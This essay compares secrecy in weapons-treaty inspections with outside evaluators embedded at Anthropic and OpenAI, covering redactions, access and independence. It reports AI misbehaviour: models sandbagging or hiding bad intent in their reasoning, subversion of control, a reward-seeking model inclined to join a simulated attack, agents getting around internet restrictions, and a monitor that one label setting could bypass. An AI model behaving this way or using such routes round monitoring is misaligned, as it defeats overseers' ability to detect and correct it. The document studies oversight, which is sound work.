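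Governments had agreed on most of this text. Negotiators put disputed wording in square brackets, and only ten sets of brackets remained in the confidentiality provisions. Governments still had to settle, among other things, whether to edit visit reports so that other governments received no confidential information. Pearson and Sims, writing for a project that supported the protocol, saw a clear political will to finish it before a conference in 2001.

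Drug and biotechnology companies worried more about what visitors might learn on site than about the rules for storing files. Their American trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to companies that nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Its members feared losing valuable information about their methods and feared that the public would associate a visit with germ weapons.

A biological sample can reveal more than a chemical one. A company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and a thief who obtained a few living cells could grow more. The microbe is like an AI model's weights in this respect. A sample of a chemical such as flame retardant cannot reproduce, and an analyst who knows its ingredients may still not know how to make it cheaply.

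Supporters of the protocol pointed to trial visits in which Britain and several other countries rehearsed inspections at working sites, including drug and vaccine plants. These countries generally concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets. But the hosts had volunteered and the visitors had no reason to steal anything, so the trials gave useful evidence that an honest team could respect secrets and less evidence about what a dishonest member could learn.

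Supporters could also argue that drug companies already opened their plants to safety regulators, and that some came under the chemical convention. The companies could reasonably reply to the first point that a national regulator works for a government they have dealt with for a long time, while an international team might include citizens of countries whose own industries would benefit from the information.

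The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He also argued that it would do little to detect or deter cheating, and that no amendment could fix the draft. Without American support, the other governments abandoned the text.

Trade secrets were therefore only part of the case against the protocol, and probably not the main part. A government may accept some risk to its companies if inspections are likely to catch a weapons programme. The Bush administration thought these inspections would not catch one, so even a small risk seemed too high. The government also had its own secret research on defences against germ weapons, which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. Some of that research was close to the limits of what the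 convention allowed.

The draft protocol allowed each state to take the measures it considered necessary to protect confidential information, subject to the protocol's other rules. Better confidentiality rules might have won over some companies, but they could not have answered the charge that visits would find nothing. They could even have made that charge more convincing, because a visit would prove less if a company could cover up more.

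### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Chemical inspectors could interpret what they found more easily than biological inspectors could have. Nerve agents do not occur in nature and have almost no peaceful use, so a factory has to explain any that inspectors find. Anthrax bacteria, by contrast, live in soil, and vaccine makers and medical laboratories have good reasons to keep them. A weapons maker could also start from a tiny stock, grow a large quantity within days, and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrived. Biological inspectors would therefore have had to judge a site's purpose from its records, staffing and equipment, which reveal far more about a business than a list of chemical matches does.

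The two industries also acted differently in the negotiations. Chemical companies, through trade associations such as the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States, advised negotiators for years and took part in trial inspections. The American association then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, whose rules it had helped shape. It also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. American drug companies entered the biological talks later and mostly tried to limit what visitors could do.

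The effect of industry's involvement is hard to isolate. Chemical companies may have cooperated more readily because inspectors could ask them narrow questions. Drug companies might have produced better rules for visits if they had joined the biological talks from the start, but finding anthrax bacteria would still have been weaker evidence of a weapons program than finding sarin.

An AI auditor looking for dangerous abilities faces a problem more like that of a biological weapons inspector than a chemical weapons inspector. A model that knows a lot about viruses can help a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, so that knowledge proves little about the developer's intentions. The auditor could ask a fixed set of dangerous questions and report only whether the model passed a threshold, which would reveal little about how the developer built it. But a model may score low because it was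 trained to underperform, just as a tank that inspectors find clean may have held a biological agent the week before.

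## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let six people from METR work inside the company with access much like an employee's. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions, but it can require METR to remove confidential information. In November Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

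### Two reviews from outside

In a 2025 "sabotage risk report", Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. METR began its official review of the report in August and published its verdict in October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of its danger thresholds.

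METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not discouraged the model from mentioning bad intentions in its written reasoning. If it had, reasoning that looked innocent would be much weaker evidence that the model had no bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would have struggled to discover this by testing the model from outside.

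METR acknowledged that it could check little of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but it interviewed only one such employee before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into one model than another.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers made METR more doubtful. For example, Anthropic had tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly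 less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught.

METR found another weakness in public documents. Anthropic relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

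### How METR judged the redactions

In both reviews METR assessed the passages that Anthropic wanted to keep out of the public report. It asked four questions:

- How much did Anthropic remove, and what kind of information was it?
- Were the reasons that Anthropic gave in public correct?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency?
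- Did the missing material affect any of METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic made five redactions in March, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR agreed that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

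METR did not judge whether Anthropic's report should have included other facts that the company had shared only in private. A company could therefore avoid criticism for secrecy by omitting a fact from its report, since there would be no redaction to assess.

Anthropic also reviewed METR's own text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. In 2025 Anthropic made no changes. In March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic could also have vetoed that whole review. METR was allowed to say publicly that it was doing the review, so readers might have noticed if it had never been published. But METR still wanted Anthropic to be able only to redact text in future, not to veto a review.

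A company's veto can still influence an evaluator if it is never used, because an evaluator that hopes to return has a reason to avoid conflict with the company. METR has acknowledged that good relations with companies affected its judgement calls.

### The pledge and the negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes its passage on outside evaluators. Amodei wanted every frontier company to give an embedded team "ongoing, employee-like access" so that the team could check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how companies train their models. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. He also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence"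 a few days later.

In private, both companies were asking for much more control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two anonymous people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports two measures under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

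Each measure could make an audit worse. Employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator with a colleague listening. An evaluator who works at only one company cannot easily tell whether that company's practices are unusually weak. A ban on overlapping work would also do little about an evaluator who left one company and joined another a month later.

Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what evaluators need to judge a risk. For instance, knowing how much computing power is behind a new model helps an evaluator estimate how quickly its abilities might grow, but it also helps a competitor copy the company's plan.

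Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work, because evaluators it already knew decided their own methods, findings and publications. It kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. Anthropic's description of its established evaluators may have been accurate by October, but seven months earlier it had held a veto over METR.

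### How well METR protects secrets

METR had its own rules for protecting companies' information before it moved into Anthropic's offices. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits how much any one person could leak, but a researcher who learns a useful technique could still draw on it when advising someone else.

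METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents at METR in 2026. In March, a researcher running AI agents on a personal cloud server accidentally exposed a key to an AI company's models. The server hosted an app that was written with AI and had a security flaw, according to The Stack. Attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports. METR received the credits free, so it had no bill from which to notice the usage, and its staff were used to seeing odd error messages when they ran large tests. In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems.

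METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, and the stolen key worked only for publicly available models. Companies still have reason to worry about handing over more valuable material, because a thief with access to an unreleased model could do much more damage than one running up a bill, and METR took weeks to notice this theft. Having evaluators work on a company's own equipment reduces the danger, because the company can protect and monitor it directly.

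### The terms of 15 October 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. In earlier reviews, METR had to know what to ask for and then wait for Anthropic to supply it. Evaluators with access to internal systems can come across problems that nobody thought to mention.

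Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its announcement named two kinds of information that it could not share publicly:

- information that malicious actors could use;
- commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power or training.

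The second category could cover much of what an evaluator would want to cite. METR can tell readers whether Anthropic required redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

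| Evaluator | Access | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Documents, written answers, some calls with staff | Review before publication, understood as a check for leaks |
| METR, March 2026 | Documents and written answers | Redactions and a general veto |
| METR, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, equipment, workspace | Redactions, but no veto |
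| Firms new to Anthropic | Less than METR | Review and approval while they learn about the models |

Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently is plausible, since an inexperienced evaluator may misunderstand a test result and publish a false alarm. But the company does not need the power to withhold approval, because it could correct a factual mistake by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply.

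### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic published one version of its August 2026 risk report and gave METR a fuller private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions, which differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

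This difference matters because a company that can use AI to improve its AI may soon have models much more dangerous than today's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its own study of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times, and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March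 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can see some of the evidence. On Anthropic's index of model capability, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

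But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

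METR also warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion. The March redactions had been easier to accept because METR judged that they hardly affected its findings. Anthropic had far more to remove in November because METR had learned much more about the company by then.

Anthropic's right to redact was also broad. METR wrote that Anthropic could remove "any non-public information" from the study. METR began the work in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, so the study is an imperfect test of them. But if the same right applies to future reports, whether Anthropic uses it narrowly will depend mostly on its own restraint and on METR's freedom to complain.

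On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the information was highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

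Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds that White gave. The committee was no longer asking to publish the missing evidence, so it could help a competitor only if somebody passed it on. Anthropic could argue that the committee might leak the report, as happens with IAEA reports after they reach member governments. It could reduce that risk by letting a few committee members read the report at its offices, as the IAEA does with some design documents on a state's premises.

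### Is METR independent enough?

The public has to take METR's word for redacted evidence, so METR's independence matters more as the redactions grow. Anthropic itself chose METR, although it set out criteria for the choice: an evaluator should have expertise, hold no shares in Anthropic, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial test fairly well. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. It also raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one company. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models for the study, and it has also received access and free use from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Free use can be valuable, as the thieves who used up $600,000 in three weeks showed.

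METR's operational independence from Anthropic is harder to establish. METR receives no fee and can find other donors, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's internal models and records. METR could therefore lose its most important source of information by offending the company.

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and acknowledged in the announcement that this was not how it should work, according to an article linked by Stan. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients and may not need the fee, but Arthur Andersen also had many clients besides Enron, and its partners still had strong reasons to keep Enron happy.

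A month before Anthropic announced the terms, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check because it lacked independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thought rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

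One reply is that few people can do this work, and many of them know each other. A rule that excluded everyone with friends at Anthropic might leave evaluators who could not recognise a misleading test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But the shortage of experts is a weaker excuse for close relationships, and METR could still keep employees who have a close relationship with someone at Anthropic off the team.

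Judging by its record, METR is probably not mainly interested in pleasing Anthropic. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR made public. METR has also told Anthropic that the company's arguments were inadequate, and it publicly disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the November study.

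However, METR has so far agreed with Anthropic in these reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low. It has not had to publish the opposite conclusion, which could prevent a product launch worth billions of dollars to Anthropic. METR's independence would matter most then, and its past criticism is only indirect evidence of how it would behave.

Gyges' point about staff also has some merit. The November study took about six person-months of work, which was enough to question employees and analyse data but not to watch a whole company. Six people with continuing access could do more, but they would still have to choose carefully what to examine.

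### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Both work alongside employees and see confidential records as events happen. But a bank examiner's position rests on law. A bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them over their conclusions, and the regulator can order it to change a dangerous practice or fine it for breaking the rules.

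Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, journalists, customers and governments would ask why. That may be a strong deterrent while public attention lasts, but METR could not force Anthropic to let it return.

Anthropic can also turn an evaluator down, which a bank cannot do with its regulator. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

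METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish findings, whereas examiners normally keep theirs about individual banks confidential. Examiners don't need publicity because they can make a bank act without it. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it can publish. A redaction could therefore weaken METR's influence considerably, even if it would make little difference to an examiner's power.

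Anthropic could give METR some of an examiner's protection by contract, for example by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting an outside arbitrator decide disputed redactions after reading the full text. Those terms would make it harder for Anthropic to punish METR for a critical report, but METR still could not make the company fix the problems it found.

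## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements give them access to material that few outsiders had seen, including unreleased models and training records. But OpenAI decides how much each assessor may see, and by early December Apollo was publicly complaining that the company had cut down its assessment.

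### Why assessors wanted to work inside

OpenAI already had outside testers, but it reviewed and approved their publications, checking for confidential information and factual mistakes, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Sample contract clauses treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential, so a tester bound by them would have needed permission to tell readers what the contract forbade.

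Most of these testers worked on a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and the danger during that time depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

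Altman made the pledge after details of the break-in became public and after Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay is normal for security flaws, because an attacker could exploit a flaw published before it is fixed. The delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a model behaves deceptively, since customers might want to know while the company is still working on a fix.

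Apollo Research responded with *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and that the evaluator try to verify or disprove them, then report publicly on the results. This would let readers see which claims the evaluator tested and which it could not.

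### What each assessor may examine

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that its developers use to align or control it or its successors. OpenAI's description of the work, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
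2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

The claims support one another. For example, if the fourth is false, a clean result on the third is much weaker evidence, because a model might have attempted subversion without leaving any readable sign. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), relevant training data, monitoring records, and conversations with researchers.

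METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, which can also teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the agreement covers no other runs for now. The second assessment, which the two sides have agreed on provisionally, would examine the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

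According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab has six weeks to review some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its staff can read a few models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

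Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Unlike the other three assessors, it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn more from the other three about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

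| Assessor | Form of the work | Main material | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; two reports | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
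| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Interpretability work, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | The internal workings of models in training | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who will work on the pilot before it starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are narrower than those in the IAEA's rules, which let a state refuse an inspector for any reason or none. They are still broad enough that OpenAI could describe a researcher who has spoken to journalists as a confidentiality risk.

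### What they may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, and Apollo will set out its own methods and conclusions in two reports. OpenAI can no longer refuse to approve a report, as it could under the 2025 terms, but it has kept narrower powers that could still let it remove a lot from a report.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which might cover most of what an embedded assessor learns. Apollo expects that redactions may include the evidence behind its conclusions. Both assessors can tell readers how the redactions affected their work, and Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

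Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it has access to at least one such model. If that model turned out to be highly deceptive, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the committee, but not the public. The case for assessing a company from inside rests largely on the risks of internal use, and this restriction withholds the results that outsiders have the fewest other ways to get.

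Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week in October, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish if it found one. If it had no access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

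This protects OpenAI against an assessor who publishes office gossip or misunderstands a remark. But it works well only if the assessor can check the remark against records, and OpenAI also controls access to the records. Chemical weapons inspectors can also record a refusal to answer, but they report to the OPCW, while Apollo reports to the public, who may not know how to interpret a refusal.

### Why readers need to know the limits

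Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right, and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which has set out minimum conditions for credible assessments.

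The right matters most when an assessor finds nothing wrong. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 records of OpenAI's agents at work and sees no subversion. If the records are a random sample and Apollo would recognise every case, it can calculate how common subversion might still be. The highest rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with seeing no cases in *n* records satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

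With 10,000 records, *p* is about 0.03%. This limit is useful but does not prove safety, because if OpenAI's agents had produced ten million records in all, there could still be about 3,000 cases that Apollo did not see.

If OpenAI had withheld all records of agents doing cybersecurity work as too sensitive, the calculation would not apply to those agents, which are the ones most capable of breaking out of a test environment. Apollo could truthfully write "we found no subversion" in both cases, so readers could distinguish them only if Apollo also described what it could not see.

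A test can also miss a problem in a model that the assessor is free to examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that had learned to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The paper also notes that scheming can increase during training and then become hidden as the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently. An assessor who sees only the last checkpoint should therefore disclose that to readers.

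The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how such a disclosure works. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could not query the main model and reported that they had no direct access to relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Readers can still learn from the findings, but have little assurance that the investigators didn't miss other problems.

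Meta-transparency cannot replace the missing evidence. Readers can use it to judge how much confidence to withhold, but not to learn whether the hidden records contained anything alarming. An assessor's list of what it could not see may also be incomplete, because it cannot include material the assessor did not know existed.

### How the agreements compare with GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and Williams's paper comes from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and appeared two months before OpenAI's announcement. It therefore offers a standard for judging these agreements that nobody designed to make them look good or bad.

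Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three subjects: whether models are aligned, whether the company's monitoring catches AI agents that misbehave, and whether security controls restrict what those agents can do. OpenAI's assessors are supposed to cover alignment thoroughly, and METR and Apollo will look at parts of the monitoring. Security controls are not the stated subject of any of the four assessments, even though the Hugging Face break-in began when agents got around the restrictions on their internet access.

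This gap may reflect how sensitive the material is, since a description of the controls would help anyone who wanted to defeat them. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of such an assessment. But METR's work at Anthropic in March shows that an outsider can find flaws in an internal system. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so an agent could escape monitoring by changing the single setting that controlled the label.

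GovAI's standard is that evaluators should get the same access as employees who do similar work. Under this standard, a company should grant evaluators' requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason. Transluce's agreement leaves the decision to OpenAI. Transluce can publicise a refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant access, but the published terms do not require OpenAI to explain why it refused.

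The agreements differ most from the recommendations in how long they last. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, because models and safeguards change quickly and fixes should be checked to see if they still work. As a temporary substitute, they accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Apollo's agreement lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks. If OpenAI trains a new model in the seventh week, Transluce will have no right to examine it until they agree on the next pilot.

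OpenAI's agreements come closer to GovAI's recommendations on disclosure. GovAI recommends a detailed public report at least every quarter, and Apollo's two reports in a four-month project would be about that frequent. GovAI would also give the company a narrow right to redact sensitive information, provided that the evaluator can say whether the redactions matter. OpenAI's agreements let the evaluator say this, but the company's right to redact is not narrow if it covers all non-public information.

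The agreements also do fairly well on escalation. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. GovAI names the same committee as a suitable place to send serious concerns. It also wants the developer to publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt, and eventually wants evaluators to send unresolved problems to a government body. Neither is in Transluce's published terms. Every stage of Transluce's procedure is within OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it, so the committee's independence matters a great deal.

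### Was the pledge kept?

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and Apollo has said that the pilot falls short of Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Since two of the four assessors decline to use Altman's phrase for the access they received, it is hard to argue that OpenAI has already kept the promise.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who is not party to the agreements, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would struggle to find out what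 was going on.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's response is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, though it does not explain why Altman promised more in September. Four organisations working at once could easily disrupt training or expose secrets if the company had not worked out how to supervise them.

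OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord on outside evaluators and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's claim plausible but suggests that the company may now be measuring itself against the easier of the two promises. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, and hopes the pilot will lead to the access that Altman described.

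The dispute intensified within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

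OpenAI's announcement partly supports Apollo's complaint. In it, OpenAI promised access to several models, released and unreleased, and listed claims about testing and internal use as well as training. Apollo could not find out whether models had attempted subversion during internal use if it could study only one part of one training run. But the announcement also divided the work into two stages and promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data for the first, so OpenAI could say that it is keeping to those terms. A contract that named the models, training runs and dates would have left much less room for dispute.

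The episode shows why Apollo's right to describe its limits is valuable. Under the clauses that OpenAI published in 2025, Meinke might have needed OpenAI's approval to make the complaint.

### Employees who speak to assessors

An assessor can ask for documents only if it knows they exist, and employees often know what is missing. They may have noticed that a test stopped working or that nobody reads the alerts from a monitoring system. Von Arx told NPR that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

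Under OpenAI's rules, if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI may want this rule to stop secrets from leaking through casual talk. But an employee who wants to tell Apollo that a manager hid a bad result probably won't if the company has to know first.

Employees also have reason to worry about their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR, which they deny doing. A company could fairly treat sharing secrets without permission as misconduct, even if the recipient was an assessor it had invited in. But if the researchers did not do this, OpenAI has punished them for legitimate contact with an auditor. Whether or not the accusation is true, the dismissals give colleagues who are unsure what they may say to METR a strong reason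 to say nothing.

OpenAI's whistleblower protections help only a little when employees want to raise concerns with outside assessors. Its Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, and recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. That right does not cover conversations with METR and Apollo, because they are private organisations. An employee could use the company's anonymous hotline, but OpenAI's own teams handle the reports.

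OpenAI could solve much of this by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with each assessor, and promising not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits. Employees would also need a confidential way to contact assessors. Charnock and colleagues include legal protections among the terms a developer and an evaluator should settle in advance. Without such protections, even an assessor working on site may hear only from people the company chose.

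### Conflicts of interest

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR was examining OpenAI while OpenAI controlled its future access, the same awkward position it faced at Anthropic. About three months after the investigation, OpenAI announced METR as one of its embedded assessors.

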